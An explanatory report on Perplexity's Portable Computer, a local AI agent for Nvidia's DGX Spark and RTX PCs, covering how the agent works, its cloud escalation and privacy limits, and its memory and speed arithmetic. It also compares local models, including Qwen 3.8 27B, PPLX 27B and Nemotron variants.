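# Perplexity's Portable Computer on Nvidia's DGX Spark: local models, offline tools and the limits that send work to the cloud

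## What Portable Computer is and where it runs

Portable Computer is an AI agent from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. It uses AI models running on the user's own Nvidia hardware to do multistep office work, such as reading a folder of documents and writing a report on them. Perplexity launched it on 25 August 2026, first for the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine that Nvidia sells for running AI models.

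Portable Computer is a version of Computer, an older Perplexity agent that runs on the company's servers and charges for its work in credits. Work that Portable Computer does on the user's machine costs no credits. If the local model cannot manage a step, the program can send that step to a larger model in the cloud, provided the user agrees. Perplexity requires a paid subscription whether the work runs locally or in the cloud.

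### From a folder to a report

Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can open files, run programs and send messages until a job is finished. At a press briefing the day before the launch, Perplexity gave the agent a folder of tax forms and investment papers belonging to a fictional investor. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* that the agent went through each document and flagged fees the investor didn't need to pay.

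A smaller version of that job is enough to introduce the parts. Suppose the folder holds twelve brokerage statements and the user types, "Add up the fees I paid last year and write me a page about them."

The model produces language. It is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which its developers set by training it on text. Given some text, it computes a continuation one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The model cannot open a folder or run by itself. A separate program, the inference engine, loads the parameters into memory and does the arithmetic on the graphics chip. Some writers call this program the server, as HotHardware's article on the launch does when it divides a local setup into a model, a server and a harness.

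The harness is the software around the model. It starts by passing the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model usually responds first with a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to use it on. Here it would list the files in the folder. The harness recognises the format, runs the command and adds the twelve file names to the conversation. The inference engine then runs the model again on the longer text, and the model produces a call to read the first PDF. This repeats for all twelve statements. To calculate the total, the model can write a few lines of code for the harness to run, which is more dependable than generating the sum as text. A final call saves the report. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and stops.

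One part of the harness, the orchestrator, breaks a task into steps and decides what handles each one. Small tasks need little planning. On longer jobs, the cloud agent splits the work into pieces and gives each to a subagent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026). A subagent is another run of the agent. In Portable Computer, the orchestrator must also choose between using the local model and asking to use the cloud.

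The conversation grows with every round, and a model can take into account only as much as fits in its context window, which developers measure in tokens. If each of the twelve brokerage statements is 1,500 words long, they take up about 2,000 tokens each, or 24,000 in total, before the model starts writing the report. The launch model's window is nominally about 260,000 tokens, or some 195,000 words. Instructions and tool descriptions also take up space in the window, so Perplexity keeps many of them in skills, which are packages of instructions and files that the harness loads only when a task needs them.

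All of these parts existed before August. Anyone could download an open model and an inference engine, find a harness and connect them, but according to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC*, the user was responsible for making them work together. Portable Computer packages them with connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub, and a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a tool can reach. This is convenient, but Perplexity is not alone in making local agents easier to set up. In early September, NVIDIA announced in *Sparks Fly* (2026) simplified local setup on Windows for two rival agents as well, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw.

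### Model sizes and types

The "27B" in the name of the launch model, Qwen 3.8 27B, means it has 27 billion parameters. More parameters generally make a model more capable but also take up more memory.

The launch model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it generates text faster than a dense model of the same size. Perplexity promised to add one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. TechSpot's *Perplexity and Nvidia launch "Portable Computer," a local AI agent* reports that it has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token.

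Activating only part of a model for each token saves computation, but the whole model still has to sit in memory because the next token may need a different part. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model that Nvidia covered in its August series on local AI, has 284 billion parameters and activates only 13 billion per token. The full model is far too big for one DGX Spark, so Nvidia recommends two working together or a larger machine.

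Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves some room on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Quantization loses some accuracy, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls. Nader Khalil, Nvidia's director of developer technology, told reporters at the briefing that hobbyists used to run models "quantized down to be super tiny", which he called cool but not very practical. He said better open models changed that.

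### Local and offline

Local computing happens on the user's machine, whether or not that machine is on a network. Offline computing is a much stricter condition because it requires working with no network connection at all, and much of the launch coverage confused the two. Ubergizmo's *Perplexity Portable Computer Brings Offline AI With Zero Monthly Fees* (2026) has a headline that is misleading about both offline use and fees. The agent is local by default, but several of its functions need a connection. The analyst Quijano notes in *Nvidia and Perplexity partner to bring AI to local hardware* that users also need at least a Perplexity Pro subscription, which cost $20 a month at the time, even if they never use the cloud models.

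A task can run on a local model and still need an internet connection. At the press briefing, Perplexity's vice president of engineering, Nate Kupp, played a startup founder and had the agent analyse a file of user data on the machine, then post the findings to a Slack channel. The local model did all the analysis, but the agent needed a connection to post the findings. Web search also needs a connection, even if a local model reads the results. Android Authority described the agent as running "entirely on-device" and also listed web search among its functions, along with the permission it requires. Both statements can be true because "on-device" describes where the computing happens, not whether the agent uses the internet.

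Escalation means sending one step of a local task to a cloud model with the user's permission, which makes that step neither local nor offline.

NVIDIA (2026) writes that running Portable Computer locally "keeps data fully private", which is true of the model's own computing but not of a finished analysis that the user sends to Slack. Nothing can leave the machine while the network is unplugged, but a user who works locally with the network on relies on the sandbox, the permission prompts, and reading those prompts before clicking.

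### Computer, Personal Computer, Portable Computer

Perplexity has given three products nearly the same name, and writers mix them up. Quijano's article about Portable Computer calls it "Personal Computer" towards the end, and SiliconANGLE makes the same mistake.

Perplexity launched Computer, the cloud service that preceded Portable Computer, in late February 2026. *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026), an interview with chief executive Aravind Srinivas, reports that the service at the time divided its work among 19 models from several companies, with one of Anthropic's Claude models as orchestrator. "The orchestration is the product," Srinivas said. "The model is a tool." He also argued for keeping agents off people's own machines. OpenClaw, a then-popular open-source agent, typically ran on the user's computer with wide access to files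 and passwords, and Srinivas compared that approach to malware.

Personal Computer followed within weeks. Perplexity announced it on 11 March at its first developer conference, according to *Perplexity's 'Personal Computer' Turns Your Mac Mini Into a Tireless AI Agent* (2026). The customer supplies a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop, and leaves it running. Software on the Mac mini gives the agent access to local files and apps, but orchestration and reasoning stay in the cloud, according to Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer*. This report therefore does not count it as a local agent. Gizmodo attributed the Mac mini arrangement to the original Computer, but that product needs no dedicated machine.

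Portable Computer, the August product, moves the models and the harness onto the user's hardware. Kupp told reporters that Perplexity had brought "the exact same UI to a fully local app", so it should look familiar to users of the cloud agent. The local models are much smaller, though, and one of them does the work that the cloud service divides among many. Running locally also brings back the danger Srinivas had warned about in February, an agent with tools on a personal machine. Perplexity uses the sandbox to address this, but the reviewer at Tom's Guide still wanted more detail on what the agent can reach and how the permissions work.

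### Supported machines and dates

Besides the DGX Spark, the agent runs on PCs with one of Nvidia's RTX graphics cards, either a GeForce RTX (sold mainly for games) or an RTX PRO (sold for workstations). The card needs at least 24 gigabytes of its own memory, and most have less. RTX Spark is an Nvidia chip for Windows laptops and compact desktops, and is different from both the RTX cards and the DGX Spark.

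| Machine | Operating system | Portable Computer available |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | DGX OS, Nvidia's version of Linux | 25 August 2026 |
| PC with an RTX card, 24 GB or more | Linux | 25 August or shortly after; by 3 September at the latest |
| PC with an RTX card, 24 GB or more | Windows | By 15 September 2026 |
| RTX Spark PC | Windows | By 8 December 2026 |

Reports disagree about whether Portable Computer supported RTX cards under Linux at launch. Nuñez, TechSpot and HotHardware said it did, and HotHardware named Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, as the system to use. Quijano, who attended the briefing, also listed the cards as supported. In its launch-day post, however, Nvidia listed only the DGX Spark and said that support for GeForce RTX and RTX PRO cards was "coming soon". Techzine's *Perplexity opts for local AI with Nvidia* also put the DGX Spark first and the RTX cards later.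 By 3 September Nvidia described the agent as available on RTX cards under Linux.

The first-day account looks more likely. Several reporters gave the same specific requirements, including the memory on the card, and it was Perplexity that was releasing the software. Nvidia's "coming soon" directly follows a sentence about optimising the agent for the DGX Spark, so it may have meant a version optimised for the cards, though that is a guess. The tax-form demonstration ran on a DGX Spark, so it doesn't support either account. The disagreement doesn't matter in practice for anyone installing the agent now.

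The Windows version followed within weeks. Nvidia called it "coming soon" on 3 September, and Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows, but only for RTX GPUs* reported its release on 15 September, with the same 24-gigabyte minimum. Perplexity added the agent to its existing Windows app. Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) adds that the agent already supported RTX PCs running Linux.

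RTX Spark support is harder to date. In August, HotHardware presumed that a Windows version would cover these machines once they existed. Reviewers had the first laptops by 17 October, when Endicott (2026) rounded up their verdicts in *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers*. Nvidia's post of 8 December lists RTX Spark PCs among the hardware that runs Portable Computer but gives no start date. It does not list the DGX Station, Nvidia's larger deskside machine, which the company had described in September as coming soon. Perplexity had announced no macOS version of Portable Computer at launch.

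## Choosing the machine: memory, speed and price

The DGX Spark has enough memory for much larger models than the one Portable Computer launched with, but it generates text slowly. A PC with a high-end RTX card is several times faster but has a fraction of the memory. Simple arithmetic can roughly predict how each machine will perform.

### The DGX Spark and its price

The Spark is 15 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. Its main chip, the GB10, combines a processor with a graphics chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*, the processor has 20 Arm cores, half designed for speed and half for efficiency. The graphics chip belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and has 6,144 cores, the same number as a desktop RTX 5070. The processor and graphics chip share 128 GB of unified memory, so a model can use most of it, whereas a graphics card in an ordinary PC has its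 own, smaller memory.

The Spark compromises on memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that a chip can read from memory. Its bandwidth is 273 GB/s, compared with 672 GB/s for the RTX 5070. Nvidia also advertises a petaflop of computing power, or a thousand trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware calls that figure mostly marketing, because it holds only for 4-bit calculations that can skip zeros in the data. Without skipping zeros, the peak is about half as high.

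The Spark cost $3,999 at launch and has since become much more expensive. In its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026), NVIDIA raised the price to $4,699, citing a worldwide memory shortage. That was still the list price when Portable Computer came out in August. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, put the 128 GB model at $6,995 on 2 October, 49% more than in August. Prices in articles from the week Portable Computer launched are therefore out of date.

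Nvidia introduced a 64 GB version the same day. It starts at $4,999, and only partners such as Dell, ASUS and MSI sell it. Kampman (2026) describes it as "otherwise identical" in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, so it should run the same model at the same speed.

It is less clear whether 64 GB is enough for Portable Computer. Quijano saw the demonstration machine using 80% of its 128 GB, or about 102 GB, for a model whose parameters fit in 13.5 GB. This may be partly because some inference engines reserve a fixed share of memory before they start. In *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a set of notes for a 4-bit version of the launch model, PassingByPixels warns Spark owners that vLLM, a widely used engine, does this. By default, it reserves roughly 90 GB on a Spark, although half of that is enough for the parameters and a useful amount of context. If the demonstration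 machine reserved memory in a similar way, the launch model would fit comfortably in 64 GB. Buyers should still check with Perplexity that Portable Computer supports the 64 GB version.

People who want Windows can consider the RTX Spark. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI on 18 November, with 20 processor cores, 6,144 graphics cores and up to 128 GB of unified memory. Those numbers match the DGX Spark's, but "up to" means some configurations have less memory. Buyers may also want to check the memory bandwidth before assuming that the two machines generate text equally fast.

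### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model first reads its prompt and then writes its answer, and different parts of the hardware limit the two phases.

While reading the prompt, a stage called prefill, the inference engine can process thousands of tokens together. It fetches each group of parameters from memory once and uses it for all of those tokens, so the graphics chip's calculation speed sets the limit. Each parameter needs about two arithmetic operations per token, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token. At 500 trillion operations per second, the Spark could in theory read about 9,000 tokens per second.

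It is slower than that in practice. In October 2025, LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* tested several models, all now old, on software still new to the machine. The Spark processed 7,991 prompt tokens per second with an 8B model and 803 with a 70B model. A dense 27B model would fall between them, at perhaps 2,000 to 2,400. At that speed, the Spark would need 10 to 12 seconds to process the twelve brokerage statements from the earlier example, which come to 24,000 tokens.

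Writing, or decoding, happens one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every token the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory again, and it does very little arithmetic with them before moving on. It spends most of its time waiting for data. This gives a simple ceiling:

**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

A dense 27B model at 4 bits has to read all 13.5 GB of its weights for each token, so the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s limits it to about 20 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters reads only a ninth as much per token at the same precision.

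| Model on the DGX Spark | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 27B, 8 bits | 27 GB | 10 | 16.5 minutes |
| Dense 27B, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 20 | 8.2 minutes |
| 3B active, 8 bits | 3 GB | 91 | 1.8 minutes |
| 3B active, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 182 | 0.9 minutes |

HotHardware reported speeds of 12 and 60 tokens per second for the two types of model on the Spark. An output of 10,000 tokens, about 7,500 words, would take 14 minutes at the lower speed and just under 3 at the higher one. Few users want a report that long, but the model also has to generate its tool calls and any reasoning before the answer, which together can be much longer than the report.

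HotHardware's figures are plausible, though it did not give the settings behind them. Twelve tokens per second is above the ceiling for 8 bits and about 60% of the ceiling for 4 bits. In the 2025 tests by LMSYS on the Spark, the dense 8-billion-parameter model wrote 20.5 tokens per second at 8 bits, 60% of its ceiling, and the dense 70-billion-parameter model wrote 2.7, or 69%. It is therefore reasonable to plan on 60% of the ceiling for a dense model. The mixture-of-experts model reaches only a third of its 4-bit ceiling. Because it has so little data to fetch, other work, such as choosing the experts and starting each calculation, takes up a larger share of the time.

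Tom's Hardware also found dense models of this size demanding to run. It compared the Spark with a small PC built on AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, which Portable Computer does not support. The Spark was generally faster, especially at reading long prompts, but the two machines' performance was closest on Google's dense Gemma 3 27B, which seemed to strain both.

A long conversation slows writing further. The inference engine stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation each round. The chip also has to fetch these stored results, called the key-value cache, for each new token.

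The launch model's design keeps the store fairly small. According to the specifications in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B*, only 16 of its 64 layers keep a record of every token, while the other 48 keep a summary of fixed size. Each of the 16 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token. Together they store 32,768 numbers per token, which take up 65,536 bytes at 16 bits each, so 100,000 tokens need about 6.6 GB. Adding this 6.6 GB to the 13.5 GB of parameters lowers the Spark's ceiling from 20 tokens per second to under 14. At 60% of that ceiling, the agent would write about 8 tokens per second.

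In tests Nvidia published in March 2026, Qwen3.5 35B, an older mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, took 41 seconds to read a 128,000-token prompt and then wrote 36 tokens per second. HotHardware's figure of 60 tokens per second is probably for shorter conversations. Some models slow down less with long contexts. A forum user reported in *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark* that a larger Nvidia model, with 12 billion active parameters, wrote 23.45 tokens per second and showed no sudden drop in speed up to 100,000 tokens of context.

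### Getting more from each read

Fetching the parameters takes most of the time, so the way to generate text faster is to produce more than one token each time they are fetched. Multi-token prediction does this for a single answer by predicting several tokens in each pass through the model, as OpenZeka describes in a test of the previous Qwen 27B on a Spark.

The launch model has a small extra component that guesses the next few tokens. The full model then checks all the guesses together, much as it would process a short prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first mistake and generates the next token itself. The answer should be the same as it would be without the guesses, because the full model checks or generates every token.

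How much this helps depends on how often the guesses are right. Suppose the component guesses three tokens, and each has a probability *p* of being right if the ones before it were. The average number of tokens per pass is then 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³. With *p* at 0.75, the average is 2.7 tokens, which would raise the Spark's 4-bit ceiling from 20 tokens per second to about 55. With *p* at 0.5, the average is 1.9 and the ceiling would be about 38. Code is usually easier to guess than prose, so a programming task gains more than a report. The formula leaves out the time needed to make and check the guesses.

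Measured gains are closer to a doubling. In 2025, LMSYS reached up to twice the speed on the Spark by having a separate small model make the guesses. The notes in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* report almost the same gain for the launch model on an RTX 5090, from about 81 tokens per second to 156, also with a separate small model. They give about 137 for the built-in component. If the Spark gained as much, HotHardware's 12 tokens per second would become 20 to 24, and 10,000 tokens would take 7 or 8 minutes instead of 14.

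Portable Computer probably uses some version of this technique. Quijano identifies the model in the demonstration as "Qwen 3.8 27B DFlash2 (GB10)", and NVIDIA describes DFlash as a method of speculative decoding, the general term for guessing tokens and then checking them. The agent may therefore write faster on a Spark than HotHardware's figure suggests. Mixture-of-experts models tend to gain less from speculative decoding, because checking several tokens at once can involve more experts, which have to be read from memory.

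Running several subagents together also saves memory reads, because the engine fetches a group of parameters once and uses them to write the next token for every subagent. Each subagent writes more slowly, but their total output rises. When LMSYS increased the load on the 8-billion-parameter model from one request to 32 simultaneous requests, total output rose from 20.5 to 368 tokens per second. Each request ran at 11.5 tokens per second, over half the speed of a single request.

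That was a favourable case, with a small dense model. NVIDIA also tested Qwen3 Coder Next, a mixture-of-experts model, on tasks with a 32,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. One task took 35 seconds. Four at once took 91 seconds, compared with 140 if run one after another. Total writing speed rose only from 38 to 53 tokens per second. Subagents working in parallel on separate documents would finish the whole job sooner, but a user would wait longer for any one answer.

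Quantization also matters less for speed when many requests run at once. In *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, a forum user sent 16 prompts to the launch model together and found that a 4-bit version wrote 30 to 34% faster than an 8-bit one. Halving the bytes would double the speed ceiling, but the 4-bit version kept some parameters at 8 bits, and with 16 answers in progress the chip also had more arithmetic to do and more stored context to fetch.

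The Spark's large memory helps because every subagent needs its own stored context. vLLM (2026) reported in June that one user typically filled less than 5% of the memory set aside for context on a Spark running a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A small group of simultaneous requests filled less than 30%.

### RTX cards: faster, with less room

The same rule explains why RTX cards generate text faster. The RTX 5090's memory bandwidth is 1,792 GB/s, 6.6 times the Spark's, so the 4-bit launch model can generate at most about 133 tokens per second on it. The measured speed without guessing was 81 tokens per second, or 61% of that maximum, so the planning figure holds here too.

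NVIDIA reports 131 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090, using multi-token prediction to guess up to three tokens at a time. At that speed, 10,000 tokens take 76 seconds. HotHardware did not say whether its figure of 12 tokens per second included multi-token prediction, so comparing it with the 131 doesn't establish that the card is eleven times as fast. Comparing the 12 with the card's 81 suggests the card is nearly seven times as fast, which is close to the difference in bandwidth.

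The card also processes prompts faster. In LMSYS's 2025 tests with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, an RTX 5090 processed prompts at 8,519 tokens per second and generated text at 205, both about four times the Spark's speed. Software has improved on both machines since then. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced speed gains of up to 1.9 times on the RTX 5090 in llama.cpp, the inference engine behind Portable Computer's simplified Windows setup.

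Older cards with 24 GB can also run the agent, and HotHardware lists the GeForce RTX 3090 and 4090. Their bandwidths of 936 and 1,008 GB/s suggest speeds of about 42 and 45 tokens per second for the 4-bit model without multi-token prediction. Neither card can take advantage of Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, which needs a Blackwell chip, but other 4-bit formats work on both. Kupp, the Perplexity vice president, told Nuñez that 24 GB was "sort of the floor", a compromise between a good experience and reaching more people.

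The cards have less memory. The memory budget below adds the stored context to 13.5 GB of 4-bit parameters. Engines can store the context at 8 bits instead of 16, which halves its size.

| What the agent holds in context | Total with 8-bit context | Total with 16-bit context |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve statements, 24,000 tokens | 14.3 GB | 15.1 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 16.8 GB | 20.1 GB |
| Full window, 262,144 tokens | 22.1 GB | 30.7 GB |
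| Four subagents with 100,000 tokens each | 26.6 GB | 39.7 GB |

These totals are minimums. Most 4-bit files keep some parameters at higher precision, and both the engine and the component that guesses tokens need working space. According to the model notes on Hugging Face, the full window with the context at 8 bits fits on a 32 GB RTX 5090 only when vLLM is allowed to use 97% of the card's memory, although the budget comes to just 22 GB.

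A 24 GB card therefore can't realistically hold the full window. It can hold 100,000 tokens if the context is stored at 8 bits and little else is using the card. The brokerage statements fit easily. According to HotHardware, when the context outgrows the card, some engines move part of it into the PC's much slower main memory, and vLLM doesn't run at all. An 8-bit version of the model takes 27 GB, which is too big for a 24 GB card and leaves only 5 GB free on an RTX 5090.

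According to Nuñez, Perplexity found that the model begins to perform poorly beyond 100,000 tokens, so the full context window is less useful than its size suggests. An RTX 5090 has enough memory for 100,000 tokens, and a PC with that card is the better machine for one agent running the launch model. For anyone who already owns a 24 GB card, it's worth trying the agent on that before paying $6,995 for a Spark.

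The Spark makes more sense for someone who wants to run several subagents with long contexts, an 8-bit model, or large models besides Portable Computer's. It also suits jobs that run overnight, when nobody is waiting for the answer. LMSYS found that the machine kept up its speed under sustained load without overheating, and its power supply is rated at only 240 watts.

A dense 70B model fits on a Spark at 4 bits but can generate fewer than 8 tokens per second at most, so more memory alone does not make a bigger dense model practical. Quijano reports that Perplexity said at the briefing it had chosen midsize models partly for responsiveness, and this speed limit supports that choice.

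### Linked Sparks and the DGX Station

Owners can join several Sparks with fast network cables and run one model across them. Each machine holds part of every layer and reads only that part from memory, so the machines' bandwidths add up. In NVIDIA's tests of Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, at 4 bits, one Spark generated 3.7 tokens per second, two generated 7.5 and four generated 13.9. Prompt processing sped up less, because the machines have to keep exchanging partial results. With a 32,000-token prompt, the wait for the first token of the answer fell from 33 seconds on one Spark to 16 on four.

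Portable Computer did not support linked Sparks at launch, so a second Spark would let its owner run larger models in other software but would not speed up the agent. According to Quijano, Perplexity was not working on support for linked Sparks, though the company did not rule it out for later. It was also not pursuing workstations with several graphics cards.

Nvidia also offers a free tool called PAIR, which shares work between machines by sending separate requests from an agent's subagents to whichever PC on the home network is available. Nvidia says PAIR works with the inference programs Ollama and LM Studio, and gives Hermes Agent as an example. Portable Computer has its own inference engine, so PAIR may not work with it.

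The DGX Station is a much larger machine than the launch model needs. In August NVIDIA wrote that Perplexity was working on support for it, but NVIDIA's December hardware list still did not include the Station. Buying one for Portable Computer would be premature until Perplexity confirms that it works.

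## Choosing the local model

Portable Computer launched with a choice of two local models, Alibaba's unmodified Qwen 3.8 27B and PPLX 27B, which Perplexity made by training Qwen further. Perplexity also promised Nvidia's faster Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, but by December Nvidia was naming Nemotron 3.5 Bolt instead. PPLX 27B is the better starting point for most users because Perplexity trained it specifically for this agent.

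### Qwen 3.8 27B

Alibaba's Qwen research lab released the model on 14 August 2026, eleven days before Portable Computer came out. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that it has an Apache 2 licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, even commercially, without publishing their changes. Perplexity could therefore build PPLX 27B without releasing the new parameters.

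The layers that keep only a fixed-size summary of the text use Gated DeltaNet, a method that updates the summary as the model processes the text in order. Every fourth layer instead uses attention, which compares each new token with a stored record of the earlier ones. Attention makes it easier to retrieve exact details, such as a fee on the third page of a statement.

According to Hugging Face, users can extend the model's context window from 262,144 tokens to a million with YaRN, which rescales the numbers that mark each token's position so that the model can handle positions beyond those it saw in training. Most inference engines apply the same rescaling to short texts, which can make the model worse at them. There is little reason to turn YaRN on for Portable Computer, since Perplexity found that the model already struggles beyond 100,000 tokens.

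The model accepts text, images and video, and produces text. Image input could help with scanned statements with no selectable text, if the harness passes the page images to the model. Video is less practical because the recommended setting for hour-long videos allows up to 224,000 tokens for the video alone, more than twice the length at which Perplexity began to see problems.

By default, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its effort can be set to low, medium or extra high, and the default is extra high. Willison called this "hilarious" after asking the model for code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The model took 21 minutes and generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of code for the drawing.

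Reasoning also fills the context window, because the model's default settings keep the reasoning from earlier turns. Four answers as long as the pelican answer would take up about 102,000 tokens. However, the Qwen developers warn that a lower reasoning level can make long agent tasks slower, because too little analysis can lead to failures and retries. Medium is a reasonable level to try first for anyone running the model in their own software. Portable Computer may not use the default setting.

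The 4-bit file that Willison used is 17 GB, rather than the theoretical 13.5 GB. With 100,000 tokens of context stored at 8 bits, the total is a little over 20 GB, which still fits on a 24 GB card. The larger file lowers the DGX Spark's maximum speed from 20 tokens per second to 16.

### PPLX 27B and its extra training

Alibaba trained Qwen in two stages. In pre-training, it set the model's parameters by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, it adjusted them so that the model would follow instructions, reason before answering and call tools. Nuñez reports that Perplexity then post-trained the model again on its own harness.

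Developers commonly do this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects records of tasks done well and adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and a program or another model scores the results. The developer adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task were to add up the fees in twelve brokerage statements, the score might depend on whether the total was right.

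Training a model on one harness can make it better at choosing that harness's tools, formatting calls to them, loading skills when needed and stopping at the right point. A general-purpose model has to infer how to do this from the instructions in its context. The benefit may not carry over to other agents, whose tools have different names and formats.

This kind of training normally doesn't change the architecture. PPLX 27B still has 27 billion parameters, so at the same precision it should need as much memory as Qwen and generate tokens at the same speed. But a whole task can take more or less time, because the extra training may change how much reasoning the model writes and how many of its tool calls fail.

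Another company, RadixArk, has trained the same Qwen model further and published much more about its method. *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,200 long agent tasks, which took 18 days on 144 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, or about 62,000 chip-hours. The new model scored higher than Qwen on all seven benchmarks RadixArk reported, but most of the gains were small. Scores rose from 79.5 to 82.4 on a test of following instructions and from 89.2 to 90.7 on a test of graduate-level science.

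RadixArk reports the biggest gain, from 5.6% to 12.0%, on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of long tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *RadixArk, 과제 1,200개 강화학습만으로 Qwen3.8-27B를 다듬은 DaisyRose-27B 공개 (feat. Miles)* (2026), the 5.6% came from another organisation's test of Qwen on version 4.0 of the benchmark, which weakens the comparison. The summary also states that DaisyRose has the same architecture, context window and conversation format as Qwen, so it can replace Qwen in existing software without other changes.

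Much less is public about PPLX 27B. NVIDIA calls it "specially post-trained", and Quijano says only that Perplexity wanted it to be more accurate than the stock model. Neither gives the training method, the number of tasks or where the tasks came from. These details would help readers judge Perplexity's test results, because a model usually does better on tasks that resemble its training. Organisations that have to document the training data of the models they use would also need them.

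The press demonstration also provides little evidence about the extra training, because the model's on-screen label did not include "PPLX" and Perplexity may have been showing the stock version. A user can get better evidence by running both models on a few of their own folders and comparing the results.

### Nemotron 3.5 Lightning

Nvidia released Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model, on 11 August 2026. Its context window holds up to a million tokens (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia intends it mainly for English and programming languages, but it also supports Spanish, French, German, Italian and Japanese. Hugging Face classes Lightning as a text-generation model and Qwen as a model that takes images and text, so Lightning is a doubtful choice for scanned documents.

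Lightning's main advantage is speed. Nvidia reports that on PinchBench, a test of agent tasks, Lightning was about as accurate as Qwen 3.6 35B, an older model with as many active parameters, and finished 10,000 tasks 30% faster. That is much less than the "up to 4x" speedup Nvidia advertises for token generation. Nvidia argues that the time to complete useful work is the better measure.

Nvidia designed Lightning for only part of an agent's work and recommends that a larger model do the planning while Lightning handles the many routine steps, such as calling tools and checking their results. A Portable Computer user who wants to stay off the cloud needs one local model for both planning and routine steps.

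In August, Nvidia said that Perplexity was working on a fine-tuned version of Lightning for Portable Computer and that it was "coming soon". It had probably not shipped by 8 December. In a post that day, Nvidia listed the Nemotron models that Perplexity uses and named Bolt for the local agent, without mentioning Lightning. The post is not a full list of local models, since it also leaves out Qwen, which Portable Computer has supported since launch. But Nvidia would probably have mentioned a tuned Nemotron model in a post about Perplexity's use of Nemotron if one were available.

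The standard version of Lightning is available to anyone. NVIDIA distributes a 4-bit version under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models, and it runs in common programs such as LM Studio and Ollama.

### Nemotron 3.5 Bolt

Nvidia announced Bolt on 15 October 2026 alongside Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. NVIDIA (2026) presents Super VL as a model for long company workflows, where a single request may involve reading a document and checking information across several sources. Bolt is a compressed version for personal machines. It has 74 billion parameters and activates 9 billion per token, according to Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*.

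To fit a model that large into 24 GB, Nvidia stores most of its parameters at about 2 bits each. Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, a guide to running the model, says that the 2-bit parameters belong to the experts and that other parts keep more bits. Nvidia's file is 23.6 GB. The model accepts text, images and video and has a context window of 128,000 tokens. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* lists the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, which Lightning also has.

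Unsloth estimates that the 2-bit version needs at least 32 GB of memory even for short conversations. However, Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, loaded Nvidia's file on a 24 GB card with the full 128,000-token window and had about 2.4 GB to spare. Unsloth's optional draft model for speculative decoding would use 1 to 2 GB of that, and image input needs extra memory, so a 24 GB card is workable for text but has little room for anything else.

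Bartlett also found that Bolt generated about 90 tokens per second on the card, and 82 with 100,000 tokens in the context. Adjusting for the DGX Spark's lower memory bandwidth gives roughly 26 tokens per second, about twice what HotHardware reported for a dense model on the Spark.

It is much less certain that Bolt gives better answers than the 27B models. Bolt has more parameters in total but activates only a third as many for each token, and 2-bit storage loses more accuracy than 4-bit. The DGX Spark could easily hold a 4-bit version, but Unsloth lists only 1-bit and 2-bit versions. At 4 bits, Bolt's parameters would take up about 37 GB, which is too much for any GeForce card. Anyone considering Bolt for financial documents should first check its figures on ones whose totals they already know.

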